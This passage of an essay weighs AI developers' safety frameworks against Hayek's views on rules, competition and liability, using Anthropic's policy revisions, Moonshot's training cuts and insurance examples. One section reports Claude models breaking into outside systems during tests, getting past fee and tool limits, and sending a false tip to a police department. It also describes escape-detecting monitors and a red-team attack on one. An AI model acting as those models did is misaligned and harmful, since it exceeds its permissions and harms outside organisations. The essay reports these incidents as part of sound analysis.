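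Karnofsky also argued that the rule was distorting the company's view of the risks. If Anthropic decided that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, its policy would require it to slow down or stop. That would set the company back badly and, in his view, do little for the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant ability. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

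This is a serious objection to if-then commitments in general. The fixed rule in the model has no bias because anyone can count ten weeks. But under a rule that says "pause if the AI system is dangerous", someone has to decide whether it is dangerous, and the bias returns in that decision. Anthropic had found its thresholds so ambiguous that they left a lot of room for bias.

But dropping the pause only partly removes the bias. Executives may be more candid in a Risk Report when candor no longer forces them to stop, which would improve everyone's knowledge of the risks. But they still decide whether to release the AI model and have the same commercial reasons to do so, so the company could describe a danger accurately and go ahead anyway. Karnofsky hopes that embarrassment will do much to restrain them. He says that when staff considered weakening a safeguard, someone often pointed out that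 they would have to explain the change in their next public report. In the model's terms, publicity is supposed to keep *b* small, but it is unclear whether it keeps *b* small enough.

### The charge of a broken promise

Many people had understood the pause commitment as Anthropic tying itself to the mast, like Ulysses, who had his sailors bind him so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. Critics of version 3.0 said that employees had described the policy to them in those words and that people had made career decisions because of it. They argued that a company hasn't really committed to pausing if it can delete the commitment whenever it likes.

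Karnofsky replies that Anthropic was always free to revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal when he helped develop such policies in 2023. But he concedes that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

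The critics seem to me to have the better of this on one point and the worse of it on another.

Anthropic kept the right to amend the policy, so it broke no rule about how the policy could change. But when it revised the text in October 2024, it said it was maintaining its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", which most readers would take as a promise. Anthropic let people rely on that promise and then withdrew it. It is fair to hold this against the company even if the new policy is better.

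Both sides can quote Hayek. He expected the rules of law to improve through "slow experimental piecemeal evolution" more than through redesigning the whole, so he thought people should revise rules as they learn. Karnofsky similarly always thought of the 2023 policy as a first attempt, and he complains that people came to treat it as a "sacred cow".

However, Karnofsky also wishes people would judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against change. This is uncomfortably close to what Hayek attacked. Hayek objected to deciding one case at a time, while Karnofsky is talking about changing a rule for all future cases, but this difference is small when a rule rarely applies. If a company expects to face only two or three decisions about pausing, rewriting the rule is nearly the same as deciding the next case.

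The timing counts partly in Anthropic's favor. Karnofsky argued against waiting until the last moment, because other companies would then learn that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. People who change a rule before they know which cases it will affect are also more likely to be thinking about the rule itself. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others rushed ahead, had not yet arisen. But its leaders already thought their models might cross the next thresholds within two years, so they had a good idea of what they would lose by keeping the old rule.

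Anthropic called version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite", the kind of change Hayek trusted least. A more gradual reform would have kept the pause as a minimum and lowered the safeguards it required to a level the company could achieve. Karnofsky considered publishing the Roadmap and Risk Reports while keeping the old commitments, but rejected the idea mainly because staff would have had two incompatible plans, one based on what was achievable and the other on whatever would make the risk very low. This is a good reason to drop the old minimum but a much weaker reason to reject a lower one. Anthropic did keep a lower minimum when it promised to maintain at least its existing ASL-3 protections.

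### Four smaller revisions

Anthropic published four more versions in the next 134 days, or about one every five weeks. In version 3.1, it clarified that it could still pause even when the policy didn't require it to. This lets the company use its judgment to add caution, but it doesn't restore a minimum. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development depend on what competitors are doing.

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. That is a sensible way to reduce bias without a fixed rule, because the Trust is under less pressure to launch a product than the executives are. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) moved slightly in the other direction. It guarantees that at least 200 employees will see a completely unredacted Risk Report, whereas previously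 all staff with regular clearance did. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. It also promised to disclose, at least in general terms, whenever it removes something from the public version.

The threshold for AI that automates AI research shows how an abstract rule becomes more specific over time. Anthropic clarified in April that the threshold meant a doubled pace of AI progress, and version 3.4 then added a worked example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3). Two years at that rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a doubled pace means gaining about that much in one year.

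Someone then asked what would happen if AI sped up research enormously while something else, such as a shortage of chips, slowed it down, so that the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the slowdown might continue to cancel out the speedup. That makes sense for a rule meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but it also means that a company could owe much of its progress to AI and still be below the threshold. Anthropic could hardly have listed such cases in advance, which is a good reason to expect further revisions.

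### The training delay of November 2026

Nine months after Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, it slowed down anyway. Its chief executive had called for the whole industry to do so that September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he had become convinced that investing in safety was not enough, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He announced Anthropic's own steps to slow down in a second essay on November 30.

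*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage. Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. Anthropic didn't yet meet that standard, so it delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

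The delay is evidence against the most cynical view of version 3.0, that a company free to choose would never choose caution. Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't expect any frontier company to slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. The delay doesn't contradict him, because Anthropic was acting on its own judgment and not following a rule. But one delay can't show that the company's bias is small. To judge that, we would also need to know how long a delay the risks warranted, and nobody outside the company can check the new standard against the old one.

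The delay also lacks the predictability that Hayek valued in rules. Under the old policy, a competitor or a regulator could at least read in advance what was supposed to make Anthropic stop. In November 2026, the company announced its higher standard only after it had begun to act on it. Amodei's wider position gives only a general idea of what to expect next. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

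The delay may not have postponed dangerous capabilities by much. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect using a model of how AI speeds up AI research. Its median estimate was only two or three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate is small partly because Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping its research. Such forecasts are very uncertain, and this one measures only time. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks mainly to improve security and alignment, and it could succeed at that even if dangerous models arrive almost as soon as before.

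In the same essay, Amodei announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Unlike the six-week delay, this fixed rule comes close to what Hayek described. It applies to every such model, leaves staff free to decide how to use the two weeks, and requires them to wait even if everything they know about the model is reassuring. The length of the wait is clear, though people may still disagree about which models advance the frontier.

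Lifland expects this rule to matter more than the delay. If Anthropic followed it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the group's model predicts that it would postpone full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has proposed an industry-wide wait of 60 to 90 days, and Gould and Bostock estimate that 60 days would delay superintelligence by about four months.

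Critics who want AI development to stop were unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised his earlier comparison of the September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

Lifland's larger estimates also assume that Anthropic keeps the rule for as long as AI is transforming AI research. Anthropic would be most tempted to drop the rule when a new model could help the company catch up with a rival, and it has so far adopted the rule only "as an experiment".

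## Do competing safety frameworks discover what works?

Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment, and other developers are trying other rules. If these rules compete, perhaps the better ones will win even though nobody could have picked them in advance. That would be a strong reason to let companies write their own safety frameworks. Hayek set out the theory behind this argument in a 1968 lecture.

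### Competition as a way of finding things out

The lecture appeared in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). Hayek complained that economists had studied competition under assumptions that, if true, would make it useless. In textbook "perfect competition", everyone already knows which goods are scarce, what they cost to make and how much people want them. If anyone did know all that, competing would be pointless, like holding a race when the winner is already known. Hayek therefore treated competition as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown or at least go unused.

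Suppose a baker suspects that a town would buy rye bread. Nobody can look this up, and even the townspeople may not know until they see a loaf. If the bread doesn't sell, the baker loses money and stops making it. If it sells out, the other bakers have to offer it too or lose customers. Hayek described the correction of mistaken plans as negative feedback, and thought people's expectations come to agree largely because so many turn out to be wrong. He called the pressure to copy a successful rival "a kind of impersonal coercion", and thought it could change habits that no command would change.

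He also admitted that nobody can verify this theory in the cases that matter. An observer could measure how well competition had uncovered the facts only by already knowing them all, and then there would be no reason to compete. An economist could stage an artificial contest with known answers, but Hayek doubted that the result would be worth the effort. People can check only whether societies that rely on competition discover more than societies that don't, and he thought the history of civilization left no doubt that they do. He thought the same was true of science, whose methods people trust only because they have given better results than the alternatives.

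Defenders of company frameworks can't simply borrow that verdict. Hayek could point to centuries of trade, whereas safety frameworks date from 2023, and there is no second AI industry with a single rulebook to compare with this one. They have to show that developers compete over safety in something like the way bakers compete over bread. Hayek never drew up a list of requirements, but his account seems to need at least four:

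1. Real variation: companies try different things.
2. Informative feedback: the results tell them what worked.
3. Survival of better practice: good methods spread and bad ones die out.
4. Freedom to correct: a company can change course when it learns something.

None of these conditions has to hold perfectly. Hayek insisted on judging markets against the available alternatives, and a single set of official rules would, almost by definition, allow little variation.

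### How much the frameworks differ

METR found nine elements that developers' policies have in common, including plans to test models during training and before and after release. But companies define danger differently. Anthropic asks whether a model would significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make a weapon. In 2024 OpenAI graded its models in four categories of risk, and by April 2025 it had moved to three categories with two grades, "high" and "critical". In its February 2025 framework, Meta started from possible disasters and asked whether a model would be uniquely useful in causing one. xAI aimed, in its August 2025 framework, for a model that answers fewer than one in twenty restricted requests.

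The safeguards differed too. Anthropic promises to keep specific protections at least as strong as they are now. Google DeepMind at first named its thresholds and left most safeguards for later. Meta said it would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe if it found no way to reduce the risk. All five companies have since published fuller versions of their frameworks.

The frameworks vary least in who makes the final decision about a release. METR lists both external and internal oversight among the common elements, but each company's own leaders make that decision. Nobody has tried giving an independent laboratory a general veto, for instance, so whether that would work better remains untested.

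The 2025 grading of twelve companies' frameworks also suggests variation, since a developer that adopted every company's best practice would have scored far above the median. Combining their practices would have added nothing if the companies had all been doing the same things, so they were good at different things, as a discovery procedure requires. But the gap also suggests that companies rarely copied each other, because the better practices were published and most companies had not adopted them.

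The five companies' frameworks also share the assumption that a company can test a model, learn roughly how dangerous it is and then choose safeguards to match, so the differences between them do not test an alternative to that approach. If models increasingly recognize tests and behave differently in them, all five frameworks could fail for the same reason.

### Moonshot's training cut

The Chinese company Moonshot has tried a more distinctive approach. It publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so anyone can download and run them. Separate classifiers like Anthropic's are of little use on a downloaded model because the user can leave them out. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot instead removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. The company said it did not want to push the limits of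 what freely available models can do.

Moonshot had also trained a version without these cuts, so it could measure the difference. It asked several models to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

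The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor, K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking. The uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released one does not, so the cuts succeeded if Moonshot wanted to avoid setting a new record among open models, but failed if it wanted a model that couldn't help with serious attacks.

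Few safeguards get such a clean comparison. Hayek would probably have liked that Moonshot fitted its precaution to its own circumstances, which a rule written for companies that keep their weights secret would not have accounted for. The released model scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, so the cuts don't seem to have hurt ordinary programming much, though confirming that would require the uncut version's score.

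But the test measures a model's abilities rather than how people use them. A criminal may find a model that solves 81 percent of the tasks just as useful as one that solves 90.5 percent, or may download DeepSeek's instead. Moonshot also has less freedom than Anthropic to correct a mistake, because it can change its next model but can't recall this one from people who have already downloaded it.

### What spread, and why

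Anthropic hoped from the beginning that others would imitate its policy, and called this a "race to the top". In its February 2026 review, Anthropic counted this effort as a success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and some companies later built biological weapons classifiers like Anthropic's.

The pressure on the companies was different from the one Hayek described, although the result looks like the survival of better practice. The other bakers copy the rye bread because they are losing customers. OpenAI is very unlikely to have been losing subscribers in 2023 because Anthropic had published a policy about models that didn't exist yet. The companies more likely followed because they worried about regulation, their reputations and the opinions of their own researchers. Later, the law pushed them in the same direction.

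Anthropic first activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025, about twenty months after publishing the policy that called for them. Companies that followed within a few months of that policy's publication copied its if-then commitments before anyone had seen one take effect. The commitments may well have been a good idea, but the companies adopted them on the strength of a persuasive argument before they had been proven in practice, and this kind of copying can spread a mistake as easily as an improvement.

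The biology classifiers are a better example. Anthropic had been running them for months when it wrote its review, and it reported that the cost was reasonable. Competitors could learn from this that a company can block a narrow class of material without ruining its product, but not whether the classifiers had prevented an attack.

Anthropic has since made imitation part of its safety policy. In the current version, it promises a "significant effort" to match any competitor's precaution that is clearly better than its own and that it could introduce at a similar or lower cost. It doesn't promise to delay a model while it catches up. A company that kept this promise would use its rivals' experiments to improve its own precautions without waiting to lose customers. But the company needs strong evidence that a rival's precaution is a significant improvement, which is often the hardest thing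 to get.

### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic's record on freedom to correct is hard to fault. The dates below come from the changelog Anthropic attaches to its policy, and each row gives one change out of several.

| Version | Date | One notable change | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Sept. 19, 2023 | First policy | |
| 2.0 | Oct. 15, 2024 | An ability to replicate and adapt without human help leads to more testing, no longer automatically to stricter safeguards | At the level first considered, the ability would not need them |
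| 2.1 | Mar. 31, 2025 | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programs | To clarify when existing safeguards would not be enough |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Security standard no longer covers any sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft is not the main danger |
| 3.0 | Feb. 24, 2026 | Pause commitment dropped | One company's pause could leave the least careful to set the pace |
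| 3.1 | Apr. 2, 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research | Readers found the wording ambiguous |
| 3.2 | Apr. 29, 2026 | Trust may request outside reviews | None in the log |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | To fit the threat better |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Fewer employees sure to see the full Risk Report | Some information is too sensitive |

Anthropic made its rules stricter several times, which a company acting only for its own convenience would never do. For example, it added a threshold in 2024 for AI that speeds up AI research, and it gave the Trust power over outside reviews. Some of the looser rules also followed evidence from experience. In its review of the first year, Anthropic disclosed that testers had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with ones they thought stronger, although the policy arguably required an amendment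 first. The company changed the rule after the people doing the work had found something better.

Other changes are harder to attribute to evidence. When Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security standard, it argued from how attacks would probably happen and cited no new finding. In October 2024 it also dropped a promise to protect its less dangerous models against distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on another model's answers. Its reason was that those models had not yet reached a harmful level, which may have been true but was also true when Anthropic made the promise.

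Most of what Anthropic learned was about the rules themselves, such as which ones were ambiguous, slow or expensive. A company discovers within weeks that a testing deadline is too tight, but it won't discover that it was wrong to stop worrying about insiders unless one of them steals a model and the company notices. An honest company that revises its policy whenever it learns something will therefore tend to learn much more about rules that are too strict than about rules that are too loose. Its evidence will often favor loosening the rules, which is also more convenient for the company, even if nobody is looking for an excuse.

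### What Anthropic learned from its models' misbehavior

During 2026 Anthropic did receive a good deal of feedback about danger. On July 30 it disclosed that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three cases in which Claude models, while being tested on their hacking skills, gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system. The transcript was among some that the first scan overlooked, and staff found them in August while collecting material to share with METR.

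In all four cases, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

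Anthropic didn't know about the January incident for about seven months. In February it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and in March METR published an outside review of that report. Neither could take the break-in into account. Someone has to look for this kind of feedback, whereas a baker sees unsold bread without searching for it. Here, the prospect of showing the transcripts to outsiders helped even before any outsider had read them.

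On October 9 the company disclosed a milder group of incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
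- It used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and had seen someone matching a description. Anthropic judged the impact of the incidents to be minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency.

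Anthropic reported the problem and also changed its practice. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for internal evaluations. After the more serious incidents, it had already built a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

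OpenAI made a similar change after its own agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Fortune, its new monitoring tools are meant to alert safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. One company may have learned from the other, or both may have drawn the obvious lesson from similar failures. Either way, two competitors expected their test environments to contain their models, found they didn't, and corrected the mistake within months. This is the best example so far of discovery working roughly as Hayek described.

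This supports letting companies act on what they learn more than it supports the frameworks they publish, because Anthropic made these changes without issuing a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has stood at 3.4 since July. But a test without the live web is less like real use, so the company may learn less from it about how Claude behaves with customers, and a model may recognize it more easily as a test.

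### Why quiet years say little about rare disasters

Anthropic could learn from these incidents because there were several of them, they left transcripts, and the company survived to study them. The frameworks exist mainly to prevent catastrophes, which nobody can study in this way. There is also no market price that rises as a company takes on more catastrophic risk, so a developer can't monitor the danger the way a tin user monitors the price of tin, and can observe only that no disaster has happened so far.

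Suppose that five companies have each followed a safety framework for three years and none has caused a disaster. If each company had a 1 percent chance of causing one in any year, independently of the others, the probability of no disasters over those 15 company-years would be 0.99 to the 15th power, or about 86 percent. If the chance were only 0.1 percent a year, the probability would be about 98.5 percent. A record without disasters is therefore likely at either level of risk, even though one is ten times the other.

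Someone who began by thinking the two risk estimates equally likely should now give the lower one a 53 percent chance of being right. To cast doubt on a yearly risk of 1 percent, the companies would need about 300 company-years without a disaster, because at that risk a disaster-free period that long would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. Five companies would take sixty years to accumulate that many company-years.

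The record does count against much higher risks. If each company had faced a 10 percent risk each year, the chance of 15 quiet company-years would have been only about 21 percent, so anyone who believed the 10 percent figure in 2023 should have become less confident in it. But this assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. The models of 2023 were mostly chat programs, and their good record is weak evidence about agents that can break into other companies' servers.

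Comparing one framework with another is harder still. If one company's safeguards keep its yearly risk of disaster at 0.1 percent and a careless rival's risk is 1 percent, their chances of avoiding disaster over three years are 99.7 percent and 97 percent. Most likely, both will have spotless records, and the careless company will have spent less and released its models sooner. A competitor trying to copy the more successful company could easily choose the wrong one. Better safety practices can't be expected to survive competition if their main advantage is almost never visible.

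Near misses can help with part of this problem. If there were typically a hundred near misses for every disaster, a yearly risk of 1 percent would produce about 15 of them in 15 company-years, and a risk of 0.1 percent would produce one or two, so the two risks would be easy to tell apart. But nobody knows the ratio, and it probably differs from one danger to another. The break-ins of 2026 provide evidence about models that ignore limits, but very little about how close any novice has come to making a pathogen.

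Judging companies by their reported near misses also rewards them for not looking. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and published what it found. A company that searched none would have nothing to report, so an outsider who ranked the two by published incidents would rate it higher, even though it knew less about its own models.

Staged attacks avoid some of these difficulties because the attacker knows exactly what was tried and what got through. That helps when the purpose is to check a safeguard. Hayek thought a contest with known answers would hardly be worth holding, but he was thinking of markets, where the purpose is to discover what nobody knows. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. If evaluators ran the same attacks against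 several companies' monitors, they could find out in a month which worked best, without waiting for a catastrophe, though only against attacks that someone had thought of.

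## What if outsiders bear the cost, or the first error cannot be undone?

Suppose evaluators tested every company's monitors with the same attacks and published the results, so everyone knew which monitor worked best. A company might still not install it, because most of the harm it prevents would happen to other people. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost or benefit to people other than the one who acts. Hayek's 1945 argument is about what people know, but an externality can lead to a bad decision even when nobody lacks knowledge.

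### A safeguard that nobody buys

Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million and removes a 2 percent chance of a disaster that would do $1 billion of damage. The company would bear $100 million of that through lawsuits and lost sales, and outsiders would bear the rest. Everyone knows these figures, and they are correct.

The safeguard is worth 2 percent of $1 billion, or $20 million, to society, which is nearly seven times its $3 million price. It is worth 2 percent of $100 million, or $2 million, to the company, so the company will decline if it cares only about its own money. It would pay if its own share of the damage were more than $150 million, since 2 percent of that is $3 million.

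Better tests wouldn't change this decision, and they could even cause it. Suppose the company first puts the chance of disaster at 4 percent and orders the safeguard because it expects to save $4 million. Its researchers then correct the estimate to 2 percent, and the company cancels the order, which leaves society worse off even though the new estimate is more accurate.

Ignorance causes a different mistake. A company that had to pay the whole $1 billion would buy the safeguard if it estimated the chance of disaster at more than 0.3 percent. It would wrongly skip the safeguard only if it badly underestimated the risk, and better tests could correct that estimate.

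Real companies can have both problems, and each can make the other worse. Managers who would gain little from preventing a disaster also have little reason to pay for tests that might reveal the danger. Uncertainty can also weaken the motive to cooperate. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha cites experiments modeled on climate change, in which players can pool money to avert a catastrophe. When the players don't know where the danger point is, their contributions collapse because each expects the others to hold back, even if they all understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. These are only games, but AI developers are also unsure where the danger lies and what their rivals will do.

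The example leaves out conscience, staff pressure and fear of regulation, which all make companies more careful than profit and loss alone would. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up, which presumably costs it sales. The example is therefore a reason to expect too little safety from companies, but not a complete lack of it.

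### What Hayek allowed

In his 1964 essay, Hayek wrote that people follow some of the rules a society needs out of habit or because their circumstances are similar, but that others have to be enforced because "it would be in the interest of each individual to disregard them". He also thought the law should make people bear the consequences of how they use their resources, whereas the company in the example bears only a tenth of those consequences.

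He had been more specific twenty years earlier in *The Road to Serfdom* (Hayek, 1944), his best-known attack on central planning. He wrote that competition and private property are useful only if owners benefit from all the good their property does and pay for all the damage. His examples of where this fails include deforestation, some farming methods, and the smoke and noise of factories. In such cases, he wrote, "we must find some substitute for the regulation by the price mechanism", and he accepted direct regulation by an authority as one such substitute.

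Hayek also had no objection in principle to banning certain poisonous substances or requiring special precautions in their use. He thought such rules fully compatible with competition if they applied equally to all producers and were not an indirect way of controlling prices or quantities. Governments could meet these conditions with a rule that requires anyone offering a model capable of helping novices make weapons to guard it against misuse. A license that only today's leading companies could get would not meet them, because Hayek insisted that every trade be open to all on equal terms.

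These pages are hard to reconcile with Depp's view that no government could regulate AI well, and they weaken the claim that Hayek's argument supports leaving safety to companies' own frameworks. If each company would gain by ignoring a precaution, that precaution is the kind of rule Hayek wanted someone to enforce, and a company can't be relied on to enforce it against itself.

But Hayek added that a precaution is worth requiring only if its advantages exceed its costs to society, and he did not explain how officials could tell. In the example, they would need at least rough estimates of the 2 percent and the $3 million. That is far less than a central planner needs to know, but even the developers have trouble estimating such risks. Hayek also warned that the need for regulation in some places does not justify suppressing competition where it works.

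### Harms that nobody foresaw

The economist Ulrich Witt is more concerned with harm that nobody knows about when a product goes on sale than with visible harm such as factory smoke. In *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt, 2011), a working paper that became a journal article in 2013, he points out that Hayek's lecture on competition deliberately left out technological progress. Bakers who compete over price and variety learn what their town will buy, but companies that compete by inventing things also release substances and machines whose effects nobody has yet observed.

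Witt's main example is chlorofluorocarbons, the cheap gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, fire extinguishers and hair spray. People discovered that the gases were destroying the ozone layer only after years of large-scale use, and the layer will need years or decades to recover. The gases also contribute to global warming.

Economists usually recommend dealing with pollution through a tax, tradable permits, or a bargain between the polluter and the victims. None of these would have helped at the start, because nobody knew there was anything to bargain about. In Witt's words, "what cannot be predicted cannot be taxed, traded, or prohibited". People also cannot buy private insurance against losing their livelihoods to somebody else's future invention.

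Witt thinks this leaves liberals with a dilemma, because they want inventors to be free to act on their own judgment but also want to protect everyone else from harm they never agreed to. To guarantee that protection, a government would have to forbid every major invention, since any of them might turn out like chlorofluorocarbons. Witt argues that Hayek's theory of knowledge doesn't show how much risk to allow, so voters have to decide how much they are willing to accept.

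Witt goes a little too far about prohibition. A government can't ban a specific harm it hasn't imagined, but it can slow the introduction of a whole class of products or require producers to look for side effects. Such rules will delay some harmless inventions, which is the drawback Witt has in mind.

His appeal to voters is more persuasive, and it exposes a gap in the case for company frameworks. Knowledge of how much risk people will accept is dispersed, just like knowledge of how much rye bread they want. A developer learns what its customers want because they pay or leave. Someone who has never used the product does neither, but might still die in a pandemic that it helped to cause. Elections are a crude way to learn what such people want, but competition for customers reveals almost nothing about it.

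### Making the company pay

If the company in the example declines the safeguard because it bears only a tenth of the damage, the obvious remedy is for courts to make it pay for the rest through liability. Strict liability, the closest thing the law has to a price for risk, makes whoever causes harm pay for it, however careful they were. The court needs to know who caused the disaster and how much damage it did, but not that the chance was 2 percent or that a $3 million safeguard existed. The company can use its own knowledge to choose a precaution. If one of its engineers finds an equally good one for $1 million, the company can switch to it without anyone having to amend a rule.

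In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability and regulation on four points to work out when each is likely to work better. Liability has the advantage when the people who create a risk understand it better than a regulator would. It also tends to be cheaper to administer, because courts get involved only when somebody gets hurt. Regulation has the advantage when those responsible could not pay for all the harm, or when they would probably escape a lawsuit.

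Either of the last two problems would make the remedy in the example fail. If the company is worth $120 million, it can't lose more than that. The safeguard then saves it only 2 percent of $120 million, or $2.4 million, so the company still declines it. If the company could pay the full $1 billion but victims had only a one in ten chance of proving it was responsible, its expected bill would be $2 million, the same as before.

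For frontier AI, Shavell's first point favors liability, since developers generally know their own models better than officials do. But his points about injurers who can't pay or who escape suit strongly favor regulation. A disaster that killed millions would bankrupt any company. Victims of an engineered disease might never learn whether the attacker had used a model, let alone which one, and the developer of a downloaded model, such as Moonshot's, has no record of how it was used. Liability is therefore better suited to harms like an AI agent deleting a client's accounts than to the catastrophes that safety frameworks address. Shavell thought that neither liability nor regulation was generally sufficient and that combining them was often best.

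A legislature could also require companies to buy insurance. If an insurer had to cover the whole $1 billion, it would charge at least $20 million for this risk without the safeguard and very little with it. The company would spend $3 million on the safeguard to save about $20 million in premiums. Insurers would compete to work out which safeguards deserve a discount, so no official would have to choose the safeguards.

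But the insurer has to be able to price the risk. Home fire insurers have records of many fires, and one fire rarely spreads to all their customers. AI catastrophes are too rare for insurers to estimate the odds well from past cases, and a single one could produce claims from everywhere at once.

Insurers' behavior up to early 2026 suggests they worried about this. In 2025, some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from malfunctioning chatbots through a product developed by the start-up Armilla. Later that year, several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Insurance for a chatbot's mistakes is useful, but it does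 little to make a developer pay for the small chance of a pandemic.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts impose extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The company worth $120 million would leave $880 million of a disaster's cost unpaid. If ten smaller accidents typically happen for every disaster, charging the company an extra $88 million for each smaller accident would make up the difference on average. The company would then have good reason to buy a safeguard that prevented both smaller accidents and disasters. But nobody knows the true ratio of smaller accidents to disasters, and the extra damages would give companies a stronger motive to conceal their accidents.

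Mengesha would make companies pay earlier. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their if-then plans for a set of scenarios in a registry kept by a public authority. A company might have to post a bond, which it would forfeit if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The bond could be far smaller than $1 billion. The company in the example gains only $1 million by going without the safeguard, so a bond slightly above that is enough if the company is sure to be caught. If it expects to be caught one time in four, the bond has to exceed $4 million.

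This avoids the problem of bankruptcy, because the company pays before any disaster. But someone still has to determine that the trigger has been met, and Anthropic's experience with its thresholds suggests that this could be hard. Companies that choose their own triggers will also be tempted to choose lenient ones. Mengesha wants an independent panel to set the scenarios and the standards for judging the plans. That would help, but the panel would then need much of the knowledge that the bond was supposed to leave with the companies.

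### When there may be no second trial

Lawsuits and insurance claims cannot compensate anyone if humanity goes extinct. That possibility also challenges Hayek's whole account of progress, in which people make mistakes, notice them and adjust.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote a classic defense of learning from mistakes, *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", the demand that nobody try a new thing until someone has shown it to be harmless. He thought this demand made people less safe, because they discover many dangers only by using things, and the same thing often both harms and protects. A vaccine may injure a few people and save thousands, so banning it over the injuries would cause more deaths. New technology also makes societies richer, and richer societies cope better with disasters of every kind.

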